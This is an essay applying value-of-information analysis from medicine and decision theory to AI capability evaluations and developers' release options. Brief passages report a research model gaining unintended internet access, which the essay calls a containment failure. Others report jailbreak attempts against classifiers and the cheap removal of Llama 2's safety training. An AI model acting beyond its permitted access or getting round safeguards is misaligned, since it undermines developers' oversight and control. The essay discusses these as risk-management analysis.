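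For an imperfect test, Böttcher and Felder give general formulas. Se is the share of dangerous cases that the test flags, and Sp is the share of safe cases that it clears. The gain from a needed intervention is b, the loss from a needless one is l, and the cost of the test is c:

testing threshold = [(1 − Sp)l + c] / [(1 − Sp)l + Se × b]

test-treatment threshold = [Sp × l − c] / [Sp × l + (1 − Se)b]

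In the release example, b is 90 and l is 10. If the evaluation is free, it is useful at priors between 2.8% and 19%. At a cost of one unit per model, the range shrinks to about 5–17%, and at two units to about 6–15%. At four units, the evaluation is barely worth running, and only for a developer whose prior is exactly 10%.

For a free test, you can also calculate these limits from likelihood ratios, which measure how much each result should shift the odds. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* uses this approach for tuberculosis. In the release example, a dangerous model is 3.9 times as likely as a safe one to be flagged, so a flag multiplies the odds of danger by 3.9. A pass multiplies them by 0.47. Even a flag leaves the risk under 10% if the prior is below 2.8%, and even a pass leaves it over 10% if the prior is above 19%.

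These formulas treat a test as giving one of two results with fixed error rates. Many tests produce a score instead, and the best cutoff depends on the prior. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that doctors test too little when they ignore the option of changing the cutoff. The same could happen with benchmarks for AI models. At a prior of 20%, the evaluation in the table has no value with its current cutoff, but a stricter cutoff might catch enough dangerous models that a pass would justify release.

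The value of a past result can also decline over time. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews, using human ratings of 2,611 interviews recorded between March and August 2026. The agent's reliability shifted even between recorded updates. After about five weeks without a new evaluation, uncertainty about its reliability was as large as the biggest change they observed across an update, although they call this estimate imprecise. In their model, the best interval between evaluations grows roughly with the square root of the cost of an evaluation, so an evaluation that costs four times as much should be run about half as often.

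### The value of studying a prediction model

In the release example, the developer knows how often its evaluation is right. Real decision-makers rarely know this, so they may want to pay for a study of the test itself. Sadatsafavi and his co-authors calculated what such studies are worth for models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. They used data from GUSTO-I, a clinical trial with 40,830 patients, and the 2% threshold for aggressive treatment.

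In their first paper, which concerns building a model, Sadatsafavi and colleagues imagined having data on only 1,000 of the patients. The model they built from those data gained 0.0006 in net benefit over treating everyone at the 2% threshold. They then estimated how much the correct model would gain, meaning the one that gives the true average risk for patients with the same characteristics. They drew 1,000 new random samples from the 1,000 patients, built a model from each, and treated each model as a possible version of the correct one. On average, the correct model would gain 0.0011, so the EVPI was 0.0005. The developers had captured only about half of the available gain and had good reason to collect more data. With data from the whole trial, the EVPI was below 0.00001.

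The study that tested a model on 500 patients estimates the value of knowing whether an existing model works in a new population. Sadatsafavi and colleagues had built the model from the trial's 17,796 patients outside the US, and the 500 were American. They resampled the 500 patients 10,000 times and recorded which strategy did best each time. Using the model did best in 75.9% of the samples, and treating everyone did best in the rest. In one sample, treating everyone had a net benefit of 0.1010 and using the model had 0.0936, so someone who knew these were the true figures would have gained 0.0074 by treating everyone instead of using the model. Averaged over all the samples, the best strategy in each had a net benefit of 0.0699 and the model had 0.0694. The difference, the EVPI, was again 0.0005. With about 800,000 heart attacks a year in the US, that is equivalent to correctly identifying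 400 more patients a year who would die within 30 days.

The 2025 paper by Sadatsafavi and colleagues adds the expected value of a study of a given size (EVSI). They again built the model from the 17,796 patients outside the US and used 500 American patients as the current evidence. At the 2% threshold, a study of 1,000 more patients had an EVSI of 0.00101, equivalent to 806 more true positives a year across the US, or 39,500 fewer needless treatments. The EVPI, the most that any study could provide, was 0.00125, so 1,000 patients would provide about four-fifths of it. Adding patients beyond 4,000 would gain little more. At thresholds of 5% and 10%, the EVPI was zero because the model was so clearly the best strategy that no further study was expected to change the choice.

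The EVPI in the 2025 paper is two and a half times the earlier one, although both calculations use data in which 43 of 500 American patients died. Part of the reason is probably that the 2025 calculation starts by treating every possible detection rate as equally likely. The model flagged 41 of the 43 patients who died, or 95%, but this assumption lowers the estimated detection rate to 93%. That almost eliminates the model's expected advantage over treating everyone, and information is worth most when two strategies are nearly tied. With so few deaths, a modest change in the starting assumptions can more than double the estimated value of a study. Developers have even less data on AI catastrophes, so estimates of the value of an AI evaluation would be even more sensitive to these assumptions.

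### Why statistical significance is the wrong test

In the 500-patient study, the model's advantage over treating everyone was not statistically significant. The researchers still concluded that a risk-neutral decision-maker should use the model, because its expected net benefit was the highest. Vickers, Van Calster, Wynants and Steyerberg defend this approach in a 2023 paper also titled *Decision curve analysis*.

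They give the example of a statistician who has to catch a train and can take either of two buses to the station. In the available data, one bus arrives in time on 70% of trips and the other on 67%, a difference far from significant (p = 0.6). The statistician should still take the first bus. A researcher testing a hypothesis can decline to draw a conclusion and wait for more data, but the statistician has to take one of the buses and has no reason to prefer the second. The size of the advantage doesn't matter either, as long as the comparison already includes every relevant cost and benefit.

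Requiring statistical significance would also make many useful prediction models almost impossible to adopt. Vickers and his co-authors imagine a study of 600 men in which a model for prostate cancer would spare nine in every 100 men a biopsy, at a threshold of 10%. The result just misses significance, and the study would need four or five times as many men to have a reasonable chance of reaching it. At a threshold of 7.5%, it would need about 12,000 men, and at 5% even 250,000 would probably not be enough. Meanwhile, doctors would continue to do biopsies that the best available evidence suggests are unnecessary. They also warn that people have used calls for more research to put off practical decisions, most notoriously on tobacco and pollution.

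The expected net benefit determines what to do now. Uncertainty matters when deciding whether to pay for more research, which depends on the value of information. The statistician should take the first bus and might also start recording journey times. Likewise, a developer can act on an evaluation even if the advantage over the developer's default is not statistically significant, and use the EVPI to decide whether to commission a better evaluation.

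Separating the two decisions assumes that the decision-maker is neutral about risk and can change course later without losing much, limitations that Sadatsafavi and colleagues set out in their paper on building models. Patients and the public are risk-averse on average, and a hospital that adopts a prediction model and later abandons it cannot recover the cost of rewriting its guidelines and record systems. Publishing the weights of an AI model is even harder to undo. A developer might therefore reasonably wait for another evaluation even if publishing has the higher expected value on current evidence.

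## How adding response options raises or lowers the value of an evaluation

Giving a developer more response options sometimes makes its evaluations more valuable, but a new option can also make a useful evaluation worthless. The second step of the argument, that few evaluation results would change what anyone does when the options are coarse, would lead us to expect only the first effect.

### A third option in the release example

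In the release example, a developer loses 100 units if it releases a dangerous model and 10 if it withholds any model. Suppose it can also release the model with safeguards, which cost two units and remove 80% of the harm. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected losses are:

- Release: 100p
- Release with safeguards: 2 + 20p
- Withhold: 10

Releasing the model and adding safeguards are equally good at a probability of 2.5%, and adding safeguards and withholding the model are equally good at 40%. The developer should therefore release the model below 2.5%, add safeguards between 2.5% and 40%, and withhold it above 40%. The old threshold of 10% no longer matters, because safeguards are better than both other options there.

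At a prior of 10%, the developer expected to lose 10 units whichever option it chose. Once it can add safeguards, it can reduce that expected loss to 4 units. The original evaluation moves the probability of danger to either 30% or 5%. Safeguards are the best option anywhere between 2.5% and 40%, so the result no longer affects the decision, and the evaluation's value falls from 4 units to zero. The EVPI falls from 9 units to 3.

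The developer is still better off than before, because it loses four units on average with safeguards and no evaluation, compared with six with the evaluation and no safeguards. The value of information measures only the improvement from seeing a result, so it can fall while the developer's overall position improves.

At a different prior, the same safeguards can make an evaluation useful. Suppose the prior is 4% and another evaluation will move it to either 1% or 7%, with equal chance. With only the two original options, the developer would release the model in either case, so the evaluation is worthless. With safeguards as a third option, the developer would add them if it had no evaluation, and expect to lose 2.8 units. With the evaluation, it would release the model without safeguards at 1%, expecting to lose 1 unit, and with safeguards at 7%, expecting to lose 3.4. The average is 2.2,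 so the evaluation is worth 0.6 units.

The next table returns to the original evaluation.

| Prior probability of danger | EVPI, two options | EVPI, three options | Value of the evaluation, two options | Value of the evaluation, three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2.5% | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 9 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 20% | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
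| 40% | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 |

With two options, the evaluation is useful at priors from 2.8% to 19%. With three, it is useful from about 0.7% to 5% and again from about 15% to 58%. Adding the third option makes the evaluation useless between about 5% and 15%, where it had been most valuable, but makes it useful across a much wider range of other priors.

Adding these safeguards never raises the expected value of perfect information, because a developer with perfect information would not use them. It would release every safe model and withhold every dangerous one. Safeguards are a compromise for a developer that doesn't know which kind of model it has, and a good compromise reduces the loss it expects from not knowing.

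### Who gains more from the new option

A new option raises the value of an evaluation if it helps a developer that has seen the result more than it helps one that has not. At a prior of 10%, safeguards lower the expected loss from 10 units to 4 for a developer that has not run the original evaluation, and from 6 to 4 for one that has. The evaluation's value therefore falls by 4 units. At a prior of 4%, safeguards lower the expected loss by 1.2 units without the evaluation and by 1.8 with it, so the evaluation's value rises by 0.6.

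Decision analysts have known for decades that adding options can raise or lower the value of information. Hilton found in *The Determinants of Information Value* (1981) that some features of an information source have a consistent effect on its value, but features of the decision and the decision-maker do not. One of Hilton's results, according to Bickel's *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (2008), is that adding options need not raise the value of information and removing them need not lower it.

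The fall at a 10% prior is so steep because release and withholding are tied there, and adding safeguards breaks the tie. Bickel studied choices between two options and found that imperfect information is worth the largest share of what perfect information is worth when the decision-maker is indifferent between them. His example is a risk-neutral oil company considering a well that it expects to be worth $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million. Perfect information about the well would be worth almost $4 million. By Bickel's formula, a seismic survey with a 0.5 correlation to the well's true value would be worth only about $0.8 million, because the company already leans towards drilling and the survey would seldom change its decision. If the well's expected value were zero instead, the company would be indifferent, and the survey would be worth half as much as perfect information.

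### Options that make all information more valuable

Whitmeyer's *Making Information More Valuable* (2026) shows which changes to a decision make every possible piece of information at least as valuable as before, whatever the prior. The result uses the value function V(p), the expected payoff of the best available option when the probability of danger is p. The value of an evaluation is the average of V over the beliefs it might lead to, minus V at the prior.

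Let D(p) be the new value function minus the old one, or how much the change helps a developer with belief p. The value of an evaluation then changes by

E[D(belief after the result)] − D(prior)

Since the beliefs after the result average out to the prior, this expression is never negative if D is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. If D is not convex, at least one combination of prior and evaluation makes the expression negative. So a change makes all information more valuable if and only if D is convex. Whitmeyer shows that the same condition applies when decision-makers choose how much information to buy. For a broad family of information costs, a convex D guarantees that the change gives them no reason to switch to a strictly less informative test.

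For the safeguards, D is zero up to a probability of 2.5%. It then rises to six units at 10%, falls back to zero at 40%, and stays there. The peak at 10% violates the condition. A developer who believes the probability is 10% gets the full six units from the safeguards without any evaluation, and any result that moves its belief away from 10% reduces the amount the safeguards save.

Whitmeyer proves that if a single option is added, D is convex exactly when that option is refining. A refining option replaces only one existing option as the best choice, and only for some of the beliefs at which that option was best.

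He illustrates this with a doctor treating a hand that may have a sprain, a break with the bone still in place, or a displaced break. At first the patient's insurer covers only a cast, so the doctor can either apply one or do nothing. Surgery is risky and worthwhile only if the doctor is confident that the break is displaced. Without surgery, the doctor would apply a cast in those cases, so adding surgery replaces some uses of the cast but doesn't change when the doctor would do nothing. If the insurer starts to cover surgery, any information about the hand becomes at least as valuable as before.

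The insurer could instead start to cover stretching and rehabilitation exercises. These are better than nothing for a break but worse than rest for a sprain, so they are the best choice when the doctor is unsure, including in some cases where each of the existing options used to be best. If a sprain and a break are equally likely, a doctor with only the original options would benefit from any evidence about which it is. Once exercises are available, evidence that shifts the probabilities only slightly is worthless, because exercises remain the best choice.

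Like the exercises, the safeguards in the release example take some of their range from release and some from withholding. If the developer instead starts with release and safeguards and then gains the option to withhold, it would withhold at probabilities above 40%, where it would otherwise have used safeguards. The range for release would not change, so withholding is refining. At a prior of 10%, it raises the EVPI from 1.8 units to three, because a developer that knows a model is dangerous can now limit its loss to 10 units instead of 22. Adding safeguards last would lower the EVPI to the same three units, because the final set of options is the same.

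Adding intermediate steps can therefore make an evaluation less useful. If the only uncertainty is whether a model is dangerous, an option that is best at intermediate probabilities of danger always replaces the options on both sides of it at some probabilities. It can't be refining, so it always lowers the value of some evaluation. In this case, only an option that is best when the developer is nearly certain that the model is dangerous, or nearly certain that it is safe, can make all information more valuable.

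Giving a developer several options at once makes all information more valuable if each option would be refining on its own. Whitmeyer found cases where options that are not individually refining also have this effect together, but these cases disappear if the payoffs change slightly.

Adding response options can also make it useful to learn which kind of danger a model poses. Suppose a developer knows that its model is dangerous in either biology or hacking but not both, and considers the two equally likely. If it can only release or withhold the model, it should withhold it in either case, so finding out which ability is dangerous is worth nothing. Now suppose it can add a filter for either ability, and each filter removes all the harm from that ability but reduces the model's benefits by two units. Without an evaluation, it would add both filters and lose four units. If it knew which ability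 was dangerous, it would add one filter and lose two. An evaluation that identified the dangerous ability would therefore be worth two units. An overall danger score would still be worthless, because the developer already knows that the model is dangerous.

### The effect at a particular prior

Whitmeyer also proves a result for a single fixed prior, which is all a developer needs when deciding whether to pay for an evaluation. If the option that was best at that prior before the addition is still best afterwards, every evaluation is worth at least as much as it was. In the table, this condition holds at priors of 1%, 2.5%, 40% and 50%. At 1% and 2.5%, the developer can still release by default, and safeguards give it a cheap way to respond to a flag. At 40% and 50%, it can still withhold by default, and safeguards let it offer a model that passes.

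If the new option becomes the default, its effect on an evaluation's value depends on the evaluation. At a prior of 20%, safeguards replace withholding as the default. The original evaluation then becomes useful, because a flag raises the probability of danger to 49%, which is enough to justify withholding. A developer can therefore start by asking whether it would adopt a new safeguard without further testing, as developers sometimes have when they could not rule out a danger. If it would, the evaluation is useful only if some result would lead the developer to drop the safeguard or take a stronger measure.

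De Lara and Gossner (2022), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, give an example in which a compromise option makes much information worthless. A decision-maker can choose an action that pays 3 in the first state and nothing in the second, one that pays nothing in the first and 2.5 in the second, or a safe action that pays 2 in both. The safe action is best when the probability of the second state is between a third and four-fifths. At a prior of one half, information is worthless unless it can move the probability outside that range. Perfect information is worth 0.75 at that prior and would be worth 1.25 without the safe action.

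Some options are nearly the best over a wide range of beliefs. In *Decision Flexibility*, Chávez and Shachter (2013) call an option brittle if it falls far short of the best choice on average, across every probability from zero to one that the decision-maker might come to hold. In the release example, a developer might consider only probabilities of danger up to 20% plausible. If it weights those probabilities equally, safeguards lose an average of 0.125 units more than the best choice, compared with 6.1 for either release or withholding. A developer with such a robust option has little to gain from learning where in the range the true probability lies.

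A weak evaluation can be useful if its rare positive results are decisive. Economists have long observed that a small amount of information may be worth nothing, because it doesn't shift the decision-maker's belief enough to change which option is best. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that this depends on how the information is spread over the possible results. If the decision-maker can choose the best test that provides a given amount of information, even a tiny amount has some value.

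Suppose the developer has all three options and a prior probability of danger of 10%. One evaluation always moves that probability to 5% or 15%. The developer adds safeguards either way, so the evaluation is worthless. An alarm from a second evaluation proves that a model is dangerous, but only 6% of dangerous models trigger it. That is six cases in every 1,000, but each time the developer withholds the model instead of adding safeguards and saves 12 units, so the evaluation is worth about 0.07 units on average. Yet it provides slightly less information than the first one, as measured by the average reduction in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. A developer with good safeguards may therefore do better to look for conclusive evidence of danger than to refine an intermediate estimate.

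### Removing options to make evaluations matter

Safeguards can make an evaluation worthless, but Whitmeyer's results rule out the general claim that coarse options are better because they force decision-makers to pay attention to results. Removing an option that was best at some beliefs lowers the value of some piece of information at some prior, provided at least one remaining option was also best at some beliefs. If the removed option is refining, removing it does not raise the value of any information at any prior. The ability to withhold models would be a refining option.

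Removing safeguards raises the EVPI from three to nine at a prior of 10%, but it makes the evaluation that moves a 4% prior to 1% or 7% worthless. At exactly 10%, where the safeguards save the most, removing them does not lower the value of any evaluation, but only because release and withholding are tied there. At a prior of 9%, consider an evaluation that proves one model in ten safe and raises the probability of danger to 10% for the rest. It is worth 0.2 units with safeguards and nothing without them, because a developer without safeguards can release the model after either result. Whitmeyer proves that removing a useful option always lowers the value of some evaluation at a given prior, except when there is such a tie or when the option that becomes the default is no better than the old default in any state.

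There is a narrower argument for removing intermediate options. Whitmeyer discusses a 2005 paper by Dezső Szalay in which a principal delegates a decision to an agent. Both want the same outcome, but gathering information takes effort for the agent. Szalay showed that the principal can do better by removing the agent's intermediate options, because the agent then has a stronger incentive to find out the truth.

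In the release example, the principal could be a regulator and the agent a developer. Suppose the developer bears all the losses and would have to pay 3.5 units for a perfect evaluation. At a prior of 10%, with safeguards available, the evaluation is worth only three units to the developer, so the developer skips it and expects to lose four. If the regulator bans the option of releasing with safeguards, the evaluation is worth nine units. The developer then pays for it, and the expected loss from the release decision falls to one unit. A regulator that ignores the cost of the evaluation would consider this a large improvement. With that cost included, the total expected loss is 4.5 units, slightly more than the four expected when safeguards were available.

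The ban's benefit also depends on the regulator knowing how good the evaluation is. If only the original, imperfect evaluation were available, at a price of 3.5 units, the developer would still buy it after the ban, because it would be worth four. But the developer would then lose six units on average from its decisions, two more than if it had used safeguards without testing. Whitmeyer gives a similar reason why his results differ from Szalay's. Szalay's principal knows the agent's prior and what information the agent can get, and can use this to choose which options to remove.

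### Options that remain open after a result

Flexibility can also mean being able to change a decision after a result arrives. Howard (1973), in *The Theory and Application of Decision Analysis*, argues that statements about the value of information are imprecise unless they specify which decisions people can still adjust in response. Merkhofer (1977), in *The Value of Information Given Decision Flexibility*, calculated the value of information under various assumptions about flexibility. The upper limit is the expected value of perfect information when the decision-maker has full flexibility.

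Suppose a developer thinks its model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, has released it with safeguards, and will get the result of a perfect evaluation next month. If the developer can't change anything by then, for example because it has published the model's weights, the result will be worth nothing for this decision. If it can withdraw the model but not loosen the safeguards, it will save 12 units in the 10% of cases where the model is dangerous, so the result is worth 1.2 units. If it can also remove the safeguards from a safe model, it will save two units in the other 90% of cases, which raises the value of the result to three units, the full EVPI.

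In this sense, more flexibility never makes an evaluation less valuable, because the developer starts from the same position each time, with safeguards in place and an expected loss of four units. Adding safeguards to a choice between release and withholding is different because it also improves the starting position. The case for fine-grained options is therefore strongest when they let a developer reverse or adjust an earlier choice.

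### When danger comes in degrees

A model's danger may also be a matter of degree. Suppose it is a number from 0 to 1, and the developer initially considers every value equally likely. The developer chooses a level of restriction on the same scale, and its loss is the square of the difference between the two. If the danger is 0.7 and the restriction is 0.5, the loss is 0.04. Restricting too little is as bad as restricting too much by the same amount, and doubling the mismatch quadruples the loss. A real loss would have a more complicated shape, but Merkhofer used a quadratic equation to approximate smooth value functions of any shape.

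The table compares different sets of restriction levels. The last column is for a crude evaluation that shows only whether the danger is above or below 0.5.

| Available levels | Expected loss with no evaluation | Expected loss with perfect information | EVPI | Value of the crude evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0.083 | 0.021 | 0.0625 | 0 |
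| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 | 0.083 | 0.005 | 0.078 | 0.0625 |
| Every level from 0 to 1 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.0625 |

Perfect information is worth the most when the only levels are 0 and 1. Without it, a developer with those two levels has to guess between extremes, and its expected loss is four times as high as if it could choose 0.5. Perfect information only reduces that loss to what a developer would get by always choosing 0.5 without running an evaluation.

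Adding a response level at 0.5 between the two extremes cuts the EVPI by three-quarters and makes the crude evaluation worthless. If the danger is above 0.5, it averages 0.75, halfway between the levels at 0.5 and 1, so the developer gains nothing by moving to 1. Adding two more levels, at 0.25 and 0.75, restores some of the evaluation's value. Going from five levels to infinitely many raises the EVPI by only 0.005 and adds nothing to the value of the crude evaluation.

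Howard found a similar pattern when the information was coarse. He considered a decision-maker who learns only which of N bands a quantity falls into and can then choose any response. If the quantity has a uniform distribution and the value function is quadratic, the loss from not knowing the exact figure is proportional to 1/N². His preliminary results suggested that even three bands lose relatively little. In the uniform, quadratic case, a developer that can set any restriction and learns which third of the scale the danger falls in gets eight-ninths of the value of perfect information. Rice (1974), in *The Economics of Decision Making*, studied a different problem, in which an analyst divides a fixed number of simulation runs among possible settings of a decision. Spreading the runs over many settings was always better than concentrating them on a few, but the expected loss from using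 only a few was very small.

The spacing of the options matters most for evaluations that barely change a developer's estimate. Suppose an evaluation will move the average estimate of danger from 0.5 to either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal chance. With levels 0 and 1, the evaluation is worth 0.1, because it breaks a tie between them. With levels 0, 0.5 and 1, it is worth nothing, because 0.5 remains the best choice. If every level is available, it is worth 0.01, the square of the change in the estimate. De Lara and Gossner derive the same three patterns for decisions in general. Near a tie, the value of information is roughly proportional to how far it moves beliefs. When beliefs are well inside the range where one option is best, a small movement is worth nothing. If the best choice changes smoothly with beliefs, the value is roughly proportional to the square of the movement, so they describe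 the effect on the expected payoff as "mild, albeit positive". A developer with a continuous range of restrictions could therefore make some use of almost any result, but halving the change in its estimate would cut the value of the evaluation by three-quarters.

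## The responses available to AI developers and governments

By late 2026, developers have many more options than releasing a model or withholding it, though they can't set a restriction at any level they like. They can halt training, remove dangerous material from the training data, keep a finished model inside the company, offer it to vetted organisations, sell public access with filters that screen each request, or publish the weights. Governments have fewer tools, and the one the US used in June 2026 was very blunt.

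### Halting training and internal use

Halting training is the bluntest response, because it stops work on harmless abilities along with dangerous ones. The evaluation group METR compared twelve companies' safety policies in 2025. Eight set conditions for halting development and nine for halting deployment, according to Anterola and colleagues. The conditions are often loose. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about pausing, and that it was unclear who would make the final decision. A bad test result has no fixed consequence without a commitment to pause, and Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Critics cited that decision in a public statement against the company in November, The Next Web reported.

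OpenAI halted some of its training twice in 2026. In August, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. Since then, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training has run without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The September pause responded to a containment failure, so a different score on a hacking benchmark would probably not have changed it.

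A developer can also finish a model and keep it for its own staff. Outsiders then lose the benefits of the model, but the company can still use it for research. Anterola and colleagues treat internal use as almost free of misuse risk, apart from rogue employees, compromised systems and theft of the weights. OpenAI's September incident involved a different risk, that the model itself does something its developer did not intend, and keeping a model in-house does not remove that risk.

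### Vetted users

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Only a small set of partners received it, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software (Willison, 2026). Anthropic said the model was so good at this work that the software industry needed time to prepare. By 2 June, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 more organisations.

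Test results seem to have led Anthropic to keep Mythos Preview from the public. The UK AI Security Institute runs a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anterola and colleagues report that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six out of ten attempts, whereas Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, completed it in none. Had Mythos Preview performed no better than Opus 4.6, Anthropic would have had no obvious reason to restrict it. No rule required the restriction, since Anthropic had removed cyber abilities from its policy's list of thresholds in February. Evidence of a dangerous capability therefore changed a release decision even though the company had not said in advance what evidence would do so.

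OpenAI released GPT-5.5 two weeks later under more formal rules. The model completed the simulated attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI rated its cyber ability High. Anterola and colleagues say the threshold worked as intended, with a criterion set beforehand, a result that crossed it, and a documented response. The response included new safeguards and the Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

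OpenAI offers three levels of access to GPT-5.5. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards. If they ask for working code that exploits a published flaw, even to check that a fix worked, they may get a warning and an invitation to apply for vetted access. Vetted defenders get fewer refusals when they analyse malware or test patches, though OpenAI says the safeguards still block activities such as credential theft. The most permissive level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, is for specialists who carry out authorised attacks on their clients' systems, and it has stronger identity checks and account controls.

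A somewhat different score would probably have led to the same response. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview also meets OpenAI's definition of High, so GPT-5.5 would have stayed in that category if it had completed six attacks instead of two. A result clearly below High would have removed the framework's reason for the extra safeguards, and a result at Critical would have required safeguards during development as well. The framework therefore divides results into three groups, and a more precise measurement helps only near the boundaries. OpenAI also applies the High category to less prominent models, including GPT-5.5 Instant, which it treats as High in both cyber and biological ability (*GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card*).

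Vetting burdens those who pass as well as those who do not. Organisations that want the current model, Mythos 5.2, must apply through a verification programme for either security teams or life scientists. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company also keeps their data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, which is a problem for firms with strict confidentiality rules. Anthropic is building a system that would run the monitoring on the customer's own infrastructure instead.

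### Public access with classifiers

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products. Mythos 5, which has few safeguards, went to vetted partners, and Fable 5, which has many, went to the public. The most important safeguards on Fable 5 are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers it instead.

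The classifiers removed all the hacking ability that Anthropic measured. Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4% of the time on a test involving flaws in the Firefox browser and 83.8% of the time on the CyberGym benchmark, while Fable 5 scored zero on both, according to Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and that Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-message requests for help with planning attacks, developing exploits or evading defences.

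The safeguards disrupt people with legitimate requests. Anthropic said at launch that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News pointed out that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on that disruption. The disruption is also spread unevenly, which the average doesn't show. A security practitioner told SecurityBrief that routine defensive terms such as "CVE" (the standard label for a publicly known flaw) frequently set off the classifiers in their team's tests.

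Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, because its assessments showed that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while the company refined the classifier. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut blocked biology requests by about 85%. Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so professional researchers cannot use it for much of their work.

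For other tasks the loss can be very small. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, but on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to the safeguards.

Classifiers also use computing power, because every request has to be checked. Checking in stages can limit this. On Claude Opus 5, a probe reads the model's internal activity during each request and sends only the requests it flags for a further check, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Most requests therefore need only the first stage.

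A classifier turns one decision about a model into millions of decisions about individual requests, each with its own threshold probability. Suppose that sending a harmless request to the weaker model loses one unit and that stopping a harmful request gains 999. The classifier should reroute any request whose chance of harm is above one in a thousand. It would interrupt many innocent users, but they would still get answers from the weaker model. Anthropic can widen or narrow the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks, which it calls the "safety margin".

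A developer with an adjustable margin can respond to small differences in capability. When Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than Fable 5, it chose a wider margin for cyber requests. Anthropic says false alarms still fell overall because it had improved the classifiers in the meantime. If its only options had been to release or withhold the model, it would probably have made the same choice for both versions.

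Developers can also adopt a middle option, such as safeguards, as standard instead of relying on test results to decide. In 2025, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its High threshold for biology but treated the model as High anyway. As with Claude Opus 4, only a result that ruled out the danger would have changed the response. OpenAI and Anthropic have since applied the same precaution to more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Anthropic admitted with Opus 4.7 that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower biological threshold. A more precise test for that threshold would now change little because the protections are already in place, but results for the higher threshold could still matter.

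### Filtered training data and open weights

Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous skills. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so filtering reversed about a sixth of the increase, perhaps because much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

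Moonshot published the weights on 4 November (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). A score of 81% did not stop the release, and it is unclear whether any score would have. But the test did show that the filtering had achieved little, which is useful to anyone considering the same method.

Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training, and it also uses a classifier to screen requests and sends those flagged as cyber risks to an older model. Moonshot could not rely on this kind of screening, because people who run a model on their own computers can leave out the classifier.

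Publishing weights also ends the developer's ability to respond later. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists what a company gives up, including the ability to monitor use, limit its volume, revoke access, update safeguards and shut the model down. Training a model to refuse harmful requests also offers little protection once the weights are public. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with less than $200 of computing. An evaluation of the original model is therefore a poor guide to what people will do with modified copies.

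The available responses affect which test a developer needs. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should test a model both without its safeguards, to see what it can do, and with them, to see what it refuses. The paper matches each combination of results to a response.

| Dangerous abilities without safeguards? | Refuses dangerous requests with safeguards? | Response |
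|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Probably safe to offer through an API or as open weights |
| No | No | May be safe to release, but improve the safeguards before building a more capable model |
| Yes | Yes | May be safe through a restricted API, but do not give outsiders the weights |
| Yes | No | Do not deploy until the safeguards are stronger |

A developer can choose among these responses with just two yes-or-no tests. The first shows whether the weights are safe to publish. If it finds a danger, the developer uses the second to choose between a restricted API and no deployment. Otherwise, the second test doesn't affect the current release. It is also of little use to a developer that will either publish the weights or release nothing, since anyone who downloads the model can undo its refusals.

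Bowen and colleagues warn that both kinds of test can miss dangers. In the scheme above, a false "no" in the first column is the more serious mistake if it leads to an open-weight release, because the release cannot be undone.

### Expected harm under each release condition

To compare these release conditions on a single scale, Anterola and colleagues estimated how much extra harm from cybercrime a model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause each year under each condition. They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then divided this total among ten types of attack, from phishing by low-skilled criminals to national-scale attacks by states.

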